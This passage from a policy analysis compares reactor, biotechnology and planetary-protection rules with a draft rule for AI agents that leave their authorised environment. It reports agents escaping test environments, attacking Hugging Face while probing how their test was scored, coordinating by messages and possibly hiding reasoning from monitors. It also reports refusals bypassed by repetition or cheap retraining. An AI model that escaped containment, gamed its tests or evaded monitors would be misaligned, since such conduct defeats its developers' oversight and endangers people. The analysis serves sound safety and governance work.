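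| Bounded cost or return | Partly: some plants lost power, but owners had capped liability | Yes: stricter laboratories, in return for restarting the research | No: the work stops, and institutions can lose funding for years | Mostly: cheap for most missions, expensive for Mars landers |
| Scrutiny | Late: public hearings followed years of withheld studies | Late: scientists wrote the first draft, and public members joined in force in 1979 | Planned: a national board whose members include officials | Partly: scientists advise, but have no power to enforce |
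| Relaxation on evidence | Yes, slowly: the NRC allowed realistic models in 1988 | Promised in 1976, workable from 1979 | Partly: reviewers can clear borderline work but not banned work | Yes for the Moon, slower for icy worlds |

One way to test whether a condition is necessary for compliance is to look for a rule that people obeyed even though it lacked that condition. If there is one, the condition isn't necessary, though it may still help.

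### Rules that people obeyed anyway

States accepted planetary protection rules without a known agent of harm. In 1960 the biologist Norman Horowitz argued that the risk from alien germs was minor compared with the benefits of "unhampered traffic with the planets", as the National Academies recount. He lost the argument, and spacefaring states have declared that they follow the resulting policy ever since. The policy required action from only a few states and placed practically no burden on anyone else. Those few states were willing to act, whereas a court would probably want a clearer mechanism of harm before forcing an unwilling government to do so.

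They were less willing when the precautions seemed to threaten a mission. From 1962 NASA heated the parts of its Ranger Moon probes to 125 °C for 24 hours to kill microbes. Rangers 3, 4 and 5 all failed that year. A board of inquiry found quality and reliability problems and recommended ending the heating, which NASA did for the remaining flights. Scientists still disagreed about whether the Moon had life, so new evidence about the danger was not the reason for the change.

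The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had no measurable limit and no sanction, but biologists observed its moratorium until the rules arrived. According to Peterson, one company enclosed a notice with its gene-cutting enzymes saying it had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments. The letter didn't need a numerical limit because a biologist could easily recognise most of the experiments it described. By contrast, critics of the 2026 pathogen policy complain that researchers can't tell what it prohibits. Universities will probably obey it anyway because the penalties are severe, but obeying for that reason is not evidence of legitimacy in Scharpf's sense.

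A point of control isn't strictly necessary either, since COSPAR has none, but without one it is hard to know who complied. The Soviet Union claimed that it had sterilised its early Mars probes to COSPAR's standard but did not readily share the supporting data. Biotechnology companies' compliance was less voluntary than it seemed. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the NIH Guidelines. A company that ignored the Guidelines in its laboratory therefore risked being unable to sell a drug. There were also stories of European biologists moving experiments to countries with looser rules.

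The 1976 Guidelines show that researchers will obey a rule the public had little part in writing. Senator Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Fredrickson tried to correct this before issuing the Guidelines by reviving a dormant 20-member advisory committee. Only four members were scientists familiar with molecular biology, and the others included two students, two ethicists and a federal judge. In 1979 NIH gave non-scientists a third of the 25 seats on the main committee, but critics still doubted whether they had much influence.

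NASA, by contrast, let its outside advisory committee on planetary protection decline. It set up the committee in 2000, placed it under a science committee in 2006, and formally disbanded it in late 2017. A year later, the National Academies still found no serious dispute over compliance with the treaty.

These examples suggest at most that scientists and engineers, who usually had a say already, will obey rules that haven't faced public scrutiny. Their obedience can't show that a rule was legitimate for everyone, because people exposed to the danger have no rule to obey. Those people show whether they accept a rule through lawsuits, elections and local ordinances. Cambridge, for example, passed its own law because its council would not simply take NIH's word.

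Leaving out the public may also have caused conflict later. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, links Asilomar's narrow agenda to the later fight over genetically modified crops. The meeting concentrated on laboratory containment and hardly discussed ecology, farmers or patents. When companies began planting altered crops, opponents raised all of these issues through boycotts, lawsuits and a trade dispute. The article makes a persuasive case that the issues were bound to resurface. It is less clear that discussing them in 1975 would have prevented the fight, since nobody then knew which crops companies would sell or who would own the seeds.

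People have also put up with rules that officials were slow to relax. NIH's rules hardly changed for two and a half years, and grantees mostly followed them, though they were impatient. In 2012 an expert committee decided that the probability calculation for missions to icy worlds such as Europa was not scientifically defensible, and proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead. NASA never gave a formal written reply, and COSPAR's policy still contains a probability limit of 1 in 10,000. Very few missions go to those worlds, so keeping a doubtful method has been a small burden. Reactor owners calculate pipe breaks for every plant, which may be why they have pushed much harder for changes such as the NRC's 2026 revision.

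None of these cases clearly shows people willingly obeying a rule that burdened them heavily and gave them nothing in return. The Viking project accepted expensive sterilisation, but its landers were looking for life and needed to be clean for their own experiments. Researchers whose funding stopped in 2014 did bear a loss, but nobody had asked whether they were willing.

### Whether the rules simply served the regulated

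People may have accepted the rules out of self-interest. The Price-Anderson Act capped reactor companies' liability, biologists received grants, and NASA flew its missions. If so, compliance is weak evidence of legitimacy, because the rules seldom required anyone to act against their own interests. Similarly, hardly anyone questioned the legitimacy of European institutions for decades, and Scharpf suggests this may have been because their policies did not threaten anything people cared much about.

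Recombinant DNA fits this explanation best. While NIH was drafting the Guidelines, one of its officials warned that scientists were "close to mutiny" because they had waited so long. They wanted the rules so they could resume their experiments. Self-regulation also helped scientists keep Congress out, according to Krimsky, Wright and Issues in Science and Technology.

Self-interest explains some of the biologists' behaviour less well. When NIH's committee produced a weak draft in 1975, 48 biologists at a workshop signed a letter of protest. Strict rules may have protected them better against Congress, but if self-interest can explain support for both strict and lax rules, it doesn't predict much.

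The explanation makes a more useful prediction about space, which is that a self-interested agency should take more care to prevent forward contamination than back contamination. Preventing forward contamination protects the agency's own science, while preventing back contamination mainly protects people outside the mission. The difference between Viking's careful baking and the breaches during Apollo is consistent with this prediction, but Apollo also had a deadline and a crew to keep alive, so self-interest is only one possible reason for the difference.

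Reactors are a mixed case. The liability cap helps explain why companies entered the industry and accepted licensing, but it does not explain the cooling rule, which manufacturers fought. The rule did give owners some certainty after the trouble over Indian Point 2's licence, but they would have preferred a weaker one. Pressure from outside the industry better explains why the rule was strict.

Self-interest does not explain the 2026 pathogen policy, which takes money from researchers and gives them little in return. The best argument for its legitimacy is that an elected president ordered it. Scharpf notes that democracies normally reserve such choices for elected officials, and let independent agencies make them only within purposes set by legislation that a later majority can change. By this standard, the policy has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the 1976 Guidelines, which came from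 an agency with no statutory power to regulate. But biologists had far more influence over the 1976 Guidelines than over the 2026 policy, which probably helps explain why they responded differently.

A rule can benefit those it regulates and still be legitimate. The list of conditions includes "something in return" because people more readily accept a burden that brings a benefit. The arrangement becomes suspect when that benefit comes at the expense of the people exposed to the danger. Price-Anderson left potential victims with most of the financial risk of a catastrophe, and without the AEC's unpublished estimates they could not judge whether the arrangement was fair.

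### What studies of precaution add

Legal scholars have debated similar rules under the name "precautionary principle". In its strong form, the principle makes those who create a possible risk prove that it is acceptable, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids every choice. NASA faced this problem when deciding whether to seal or vent the Apollo capsule.

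Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes companies study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt, and that it doesn't require demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. The 1976 Guidelines worked partly this way, since a biologist who showed that a piece of DNA was harmless could use a simpler laboratory.

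Both arguments have merit, but Sunstein's applies mainly to a general principle. The AEC's cooling rule covered one kind of accident, and owners could estimate the cost of compliance. This is a reason to keep the named scenario on the list of conditions, even though biologists once obeyed a rule that contained no number. Sunstein's objection applies more strongly to the 2026 pathogen policy, because a broad ban on risky experiments could also stop work that would make the next outbreak less deadly.

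Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, gives a better reason for acting early. He argues that the best justification for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience, rather than uncertainty by itself. This is close to Häfele's view of reactors. The justification is weaker where people can learn from safe experiments. Biologists could learn a lot about K-12 from mice in a sealed laboratory, so they had less reason to keep strict rules in place for long.

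Wiener also suggests that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar dangers. If so, experts will often propose such rules before they have much public support. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 fit this pattern, but by 1976 some residents of Cambridge were more alarmed than most molecular biologists.

Other studies ask why countries guard against different dangers. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found that neither was more cautious overall. They considered five explanations: sensible differences in response to each risk, political systems, public perceptions, protection of domestic industry, and legal systems. None fully explained the pattern, and the details of each risk mattered more than general differences between the United States and Europe.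 Fabry and Garbasso (2014) report that a later book co-edited by Wiener reached the same conclusion, with precaution occasional and selective on both sides of the Atlantic.

The idea that countries regulate to protect domestic industry applies the self-interest explanation to whole countries. This idea has had limited success, which is some evidence against explaining the rules by self-interest alone. The evidence is indirect because the comparison covered risks in general, not only catastrophes that had never happened.

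The debate over recombinant DNA also supports the idea that details matter. The moratorium had stronger public support in Britain than in the United States, and a recent accident explains this difference at least as well as the British character does. In 1973 a technician caught smallpox from a London laboratory and passed it to others, and two people died.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, gives national politics more weight. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff 2005) reports systematic differences in how Britain, Germany and the United States regulated biotechnology, including stem cells and assisted reproduction. In her book *Designs on Nature*, she argues that features of a country's politics help explain both the policies it adopts and whether people see them as legitimate. Her findings do not necessarily contradict those of Wiener and Rogers, because a country may have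 a settled way of arguing about biotechnology without being especially cautious about everything else.

If she is right, the six conditions may not matter equally everywhere. Most of the evidence for them comes from the United States, and even COSPAR's policy largely began there. Fixed limits made the American cooling rule easier to check and to argue about in public, but the judges in *Kalkar* distrusted such limits.

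## Why a reactor-style accident rule is hard to write for AI

No AI law in force in 2026 sets a measured limit on loss of control. The American reactor cooling rule of 1973–74 looks like a useful model for such a limit, because the AEC wrote it without knowing how often large pipes break. The AI column in the table is an invented draft that applies the rule's steps to an AI agent that leaves the environment its developer authorised.

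| Part of the rule | Reactor cooling | Draft for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating event | The largest coolant pipe breaks completely | An agent in training or testing gains unauthorised access to the internet |
| Worst-case assumptions | Slightly more than full power, 20 per cent extra decay heat, the worst single equipment failure | The agent is as capable as its best test result, it tries to stay out, and the most useful remaining barrier fails |
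| Barriers | Cladding, emergency cooling, containment | Isolated machines, monitoring, an emergency stop |
| Required analysis | Fuel temperature after breaks of many sizes | How far the agent gets, after many kinds of escape, before the developer stops it |
| Acceptance criterion | Cladding no hotter than 2,200 °F, and four other limits | Every copy of the agent stopped within an hour, and no copy of the model's weights outside the developer's systems |

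The initiating event is the easy part of the rule to write, because agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments in 2026, whereas the AEC had to postulate a pipe break that no power reactor had suffered. But an escape has no natural maximum like the full width of a reactor's largest pipe, so whoever drafts the rule can always imagine a worse one. An agent might reach one public chatbot, as OpenAI's did in September, or it might get an administrator's password at a large cloud provider.

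### The size of the hazard

A reactor's core can give off only so much heat and radioactivity, and its owner knows both limits. The AEC could therefore make very pessimistic assumptions about an accident, and a well-designed plant would still survive it.

AI regulators have no such ceiling. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people and proposes perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

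Perplexity is at least a number that a developer can calculate, like a cladding temperature. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

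Without a known upper limit on what an AI agent can do, it is hard to choose a worst case. If the rule assumes an ordinary agent, the analysis may miss the danger. If it assumes an agent that can defeat any software barrier, every developer fails and the rule becomes a ban. As a compromise, the draft uses the agent's best test result, but this understates the agent's abilities if it held back during the test or has had more training since.

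### From an escape to harm

After a reactor pipe breaks, pressure, heat transfer and the reaction between zirconium and steam determine what happens next. Experts distrusted the AEC's computer models of this process, but they could build a small reactor to check them. AI regulators have no comparable physical laws to calculate with. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that how an AI model makes decisions is opaque and changes with each round of training. It compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, and no formula based on training compute would have predicted that.

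It isn't clear which assumptions about an AI agent are pessimistic. More decay heat is always worse for a reactor, but more skill isn't necessarily worse in an agent. A clumsy agent might crash a hospital's network on its first day, while a skilful one might do nothing noticeable for months.

Reactor regulators also had an agreed measure of harm. They could express very different accidents as a dose in rem and compare each dose with a limit. Deaths and dollars can measure the damage an agent does but not whether people can regain control of it, so the draft uses time as its measure.

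The draft's one hour is slightly stricter than what OpenAI already aims for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company wants an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A stop order then halts further output from research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These steps add up to just over an hour. But OpenAI starts counting only when something looks wrong, and in July the company did not recognise its own agents' attack until a week after it ended.

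The cladding limit doesn't measure harm directly either, but the AEC based it on experiments that tested when cladding turns brittle. No experiment shows that people can recover from an agent stopped after 50 minutes but not from one stopped after 70. The July attack lasted three days, so it would still have exceeded the draft limit.

### Tests of the parts

An engineer can test a relay thousands of times and combine its failure rate with those of other parts. Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that this works for a neural network, because nobody can divide one neatly into components with separate functions. The barriers around the model are more like ordinary equipment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes cutting its training computers off from the live internet and having teams of its strongest models try to get out. If the models fail, the barrier works against them, but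 the next model may be better at breaking through.

Unlike a relay, a model might also behave differently because someone is testing it, and OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether their models recognise tests. Tests can still be useful. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built tests from real incidents with a long-running model, and that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is encouraging evidence about kinds of failure that have already happened, but much weaker evidence about new kinds.

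### Three barriers, with invented numbers

Suppose that isolation, monitoring and the emergency stop each fail once in 100 demands. These figures are only an illustration. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables all three at once. The probability becomes

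(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001, or about one in 1,000.

The shared cause makes failure of all the barriers a thousand times more likely, and General Electric's figure for reactor shutdown was far too low for the same reason. To reduce the risk from shared causes to one in a million without improving the barriers themselves, the developer would have to ensure that only one failure in 10,000 had a common cause.

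The barriers against AI loss of control probably share several causes of failure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitor and the agent are built on the same model, they may have the same blind spots. OpenAI also treats alignment, meaning training a model to act as its developers intend, as a layer of protection. But an agent that is trying to stay outside its authorised environment is already misaligned, so the analysis can't count alignment as an additional barrier. The same misalignment might also lead the agent to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

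An AI agent may search for gaps in the barriers around it, but the calculation so far treats failures as chance events, like a pipe breaking at a weak weld. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as in the July incident, each make one attempt on barriers that fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one agent gets through is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent.

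Real attempts would not be independent. The July agents exchanged messages, so one that found a gap could have told the others. The agent that escaped in September used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. An agent that knows about such a flaw is almost certain to get through until somebody fixes it, even if earlier agents rarely found it, so a fixed failure rate can't describe this kind of barrier.

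A tester could still report a narrower result, such as that the barrier held for 500 hours against a particular model with particular tools. Safes have similar ratings for how many minutes they resist a burglar with specified equipment. But burglars' tools improve slowly, while the strongest AI models of 2026 were released months apart, so a barrier's rating could soon be out of date.

### Risk assessment in broad bands

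Wisakanto and colleagues try to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to these difficulties. An assessor examines how a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to outside systems could each cause harm. The assessor then traces how that harm could reach people and institutions, working both forwards from the model and backwards from the harm, much as Rasmussen's team did with event trees and fault trees. For an agent that might steal sensitive information, the assessor works out the possible routes in theory and uses tests to find which ones work.

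The main change is that assessors, who have few failure statistics, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This makes weak assumptions easier for critics to find. But multiplying the bands produces much wider ones. If a harm requires three steps, and the probability of each is known only to within a factor of ten, the estimate for the whole chain can span a factor of 1,000.

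The method also works only if experts can choose the right band for events that have never happened. Like the *Reactor Safety Study*, it covers only the dangers that someone has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin for the rest, but the method provides no way to calculate how large the margin should be.

### Thresholds for capabilities

Most AI companies base their limits on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies of this kind, the first piloted in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" may not be deployed until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" its risks, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness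 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026.

A capability threshold can show when a developer needs stronger precautions, provided that tests reveal the model's full ability and the chosen ability is the one that matters. It doesn't show whether the precautions are good enough, and the phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves that to judgment. The threshold is like a rule that requires emergency cooling in large nuclear plants but sets no temperature limit for judging whether the cooling works.

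OpenAI's November proposal goes a little further by requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That ability is easier to test than the probability of catastrophe. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

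### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. The developer states a claim, such as "this agent cannot reach the internet during training", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the method partly because it is flexible and partly because writing the argument out helps people find its flaws.

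Anthropic suggested in 2024 that a safety case would ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably out of reach, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. A safety case that established such a limit would supply the missing acceptance criterion, but this would require solving the problem of shared causes and adaptive agents.

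OpenAI was more modest in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent got past its internet restrictions. It said developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

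The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* describes the practices OpenAI wants such documents to cover:

- Developers should check training tasks for loopholes and avoid rewarding models that exploit them.
- The automated graders that score a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to disguise that reasoning.
- Partly trained versions of the model should attack the barriers, so that developers can find and close gaps.
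- Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can later alter.
- Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically.

An inspector could check most of these items, and several address failures that have happened. But they describe precautions without stating how much risk may remain, and they cover only this stage of training, not deployment. By November OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, though its own committees oversee those decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the September guidelines would be far better than existing practice if fully carried out, but perhaps still not enough.

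Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power, which they consider the closest parallel to advanced AI. They argue that better catalogues of AI risks have made nuclear-style safety cases easier to apply to AI. These catalogues help in choosing scenarios, but they don't supply the physics or the failure rates. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan before Fukushima, where officials followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. A long safety case could hide a problem in the same way.

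### The dispute over probabilities

Some critics object to basing policy on AI catastrophe estimates at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject each for extinction caused by AI:

- **Past events.** Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. No comparable record exists for human extinction or for losing control of a superintelligent system.
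- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen many small impacts and know how energy relates to frequency. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which nobody has an equivalent model.
- **Expert judgment.** In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument changed few minds.

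A good forecasting record doesn't settle whose estimate of a tiny risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. With one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to reliably tell this forecaster from a perfect one. An expert could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

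They also argue that a government acts illegitimately if it restricts people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a policymaker who relies on a probability must therefore be able to explain it. They want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

The criticism of the risk estimates is convincing. The record of AI accidents doesn't make them more reliable. As titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, projecting from deaths so far would probably give a tiny figure that described only present technology. But if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor also have little basis for their further claim that restricting development would probably increase it.

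Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking how much the evidence supports an outcome and how much it leaves that outcome possible. Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in rolling a star is one in six. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is four in six. The gap between the two figures represents ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

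With AI, there is a large difference between having evidence for a catastrophe and being unable to rule one out. One group of worried experts put the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. Lohn shows that this could mean they were 25 per cent certain of catastrophe and 75 per cent certain of safety. It could also mean they were 0.1 per cent certain of catastrophe and 0.3 per cent certain of safety, with the remaining 99.6 per cent reflecting ignorance. In the second case, catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent, because only 0.3 per cent is assigned to safety, but there is almost no evidence for it. That might justify research and cheap precautions, but it would be a poor reason for a costly ban.

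### What the reactor precedent can answer

The history of reactor rules is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In the mid-1960s the AEC's probability estimates differed by a factor of 20 trillion, far more than estimates about AI do, yet the AEC still wrote a cooling rule by assuming the accident would happen. A government could likewise assume that an AI agent escapes, without first deciding whether the chance of extinction is 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent.

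The reactor precedent is a good reply to the claim that binding rules need credible probabilities, but AI regulators have no equivalent of the physics that reactor regulators relied on. The AEC didn't need to estimate how often pipes would break because engineers could calculate and test what a break would do. An AI regulator can assume that an agent escapes, but it can't calculate what the agent will do next. The precedent therefore supports a rule about things the developer controls, such as how well it isolates agents and how quickly it detects and stops them. It gives much less support to a claim that any particular stopping time prevents catastrophe.

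Such a rule would also meet much of Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face even if AI never threatens anyone's survival. A limit on how capable models may become is harder to defend this way, because its downsides could be very large and its benefit depends mainly on the later, untested part of the loss-of-control scenario.

Under the test drawn from the German and European court rulings, a risk must have a coherent mechanism that science allows and observation has not ruled out. Applying this test gives a similar result. The risk of agents leaving their test environments easily passes, because this has already happened. Lasting loss of control would also require an agent to copy its weights, obtain computers to run on, and keep people from finding or removing the copies. None of this contradicts established science. Software can be copied, and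 criminals already run programs on stolen machines.

Observation hasn't ruled out AI loss of control either. Before CERN's collider started running, cosmic rays had already produced collisions at least as energetic as its own without causing a catastrophe. There is no comparable evidence for AI systems more capable than today's, and the safe use of weaker models doesn't show that more capable ones would be safe.

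The least clear part of the mechanism is the last step, in which loss of control becomes permanent. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, whose owners might notice an intruder and switch it off. Anyone who predicts permanent loss of control has to explain how the agent would get past those owners, and saying that it would be very intelligent explains little. By the standard that German judges applied to the collider complaint, the case for AI loss of control is probably specific enough to justify duties to investigate and contain the risk. A court would have more reason to hesitate if asked to force an unwilling government to ban the development of stronger models.

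## Who can be bound, what can be contained and when rules can relax

A rule about isolating and stopping AI agents would bind only the developers that a government can reach. Governments could enforce the older rules through reactor licences, launch approvals and research grants. Companies, however, fund the most advanced AI models themselves and sell them around the world.

A licensing law can bind privately funded work, which conditions on grants do not cover. The 2026 pathogen policy relies on grant conditions, so it hardly affects a laboratory with its own funds. Power companies also paid for reactors, but the AEC could still refuse them because federal law made it illegal to run a reactor without a licence. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue for similar licensing of AI, with approval required before a company develops a new system or uses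 one in a new setting. Congress or the EU could require this by statute, but neither can license a laboratory in another country. They can close their markets to an unlicensed developer, but that achieves little if the developer gives its model away online.

### Chips and the four-month gap

Advanced AI depends on one scarce physical input, specialised chips. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find the comparison with nuclear weapons mostly misleading, but accept that a large model needs these chips much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The largest training runs also need big buildings and a lot of electricity, and only a few firms can afford them. The American and Chinese governments could probably bind most of these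 firms if they acted together.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around as enriched uranium. The main techniques are public, and rivals can match the best models within months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how many months open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

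The real gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all of their best models. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that the gap is almost twice as wide as public benchmarks suggest. If this applies to Epoch's figure, the gap is seven or eight months. Results for hacking ability are similar. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months, from October 2026.

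Training is also becoming more efficient, so laws that apply above a fixed amount of training computation will miss more and more models of any given ability. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. This is below both the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the Californian one of 10²⁶. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but it must justify doing so.

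Part of the saving may come from distillation, or training a model on the output of a larger one. American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If the followers depend on the leaders' models, a rule that slowed the leaders would also slow them.

Cheaper computing also means an escaped agent might not need specialised hardware for long. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models within a year. The difficulty of finding suitable hardware may therefore protect people from agents of a given ability for only about a year. A single home computer would still run far fewer agents than a data centre.

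Control over chips gives governments leverage over whoever trains the most capable model first. This helps guard against loss of control, because a dangerous new ability would probably appear first at a large company already subject to the rules, giving everyone else some months to prepare. Chip controls won't stop the ability from spreading, and some chips get past them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia helped supply restricted chips to China, and a push in Congress for tighter export controls.

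### Published weights

An operator can shut down a reactor, and a laboratory can lock a Martian sample in a cabinet. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can similarly watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

Retraining can also remove the safeguards built into a model. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which MIT researchers spent about $200 retraining a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million. The model had previously refused to answer questions about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, but it answered them after the retraining.

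Publishing a model's weights is not loss of control by the Bengio panel's definition, because each user can still switch off their own copy. But if people discovered after publication that the model tended to leave its authorised environment, nobody could switch off every copy or make every user install a corrected version.

Closed models are hard to contain for a different reason. A reactor can work behind thick walls because only the electricity has to come out, but an agent that repairs software or books travel has to act on other people's systems to be useful. A developer can cut the agent off from the internet during training and testing, but not in ordinary use, so the isolation in the draft rule protects people only before release.

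Regulators have dealt with other irreversible steps by acting in advance. Nobody can recall an escaped microbe or remove bacteria that have spread on Mars, so NIH restricted the release of recombinant organisms, and NASA cleans landers before launch. Duties on AI can also apply before release. Publishing a model's weights is easier to regulate than an accidental escape, because the developer chooses when to do it. Theft of the weights is more like an escape, and developers can prevent it only through security.

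Biologists also had weakened strains of K-12 that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weaker safeguard. When the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tests, AISI got past the refusals by repeating the requests a few times. A model that had never learned the dangerous skill would be more like a weakened strain, but a model that had never learned to hack would be much less useful to programmers and security staff.

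American policy does not yet control AI models at the point of publication. The country has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but it has a voluntary government review of advanced models. The administration had still not published that review when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in October. The review was to exempt open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government would thus examine models that developers can withdraw but not open models, which they cannot. One possible defence is that open models trail the frontier, so officials will usually have seen similar abilities already, though with safeguards that the open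 versions may lack.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, in exchange for regularly publishing capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations. The evaluations would come at the right time, before release, but the policy would also increase the number of models that nobody can recall.

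Open models benefit users, who can run them privately, adapt them and study them. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. Epoch has since reported evidence for the critic's view. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers keep that advantage only until the update arrives, so how long it lasts depends partly on how fast defenders act.

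### Clean tests that expire

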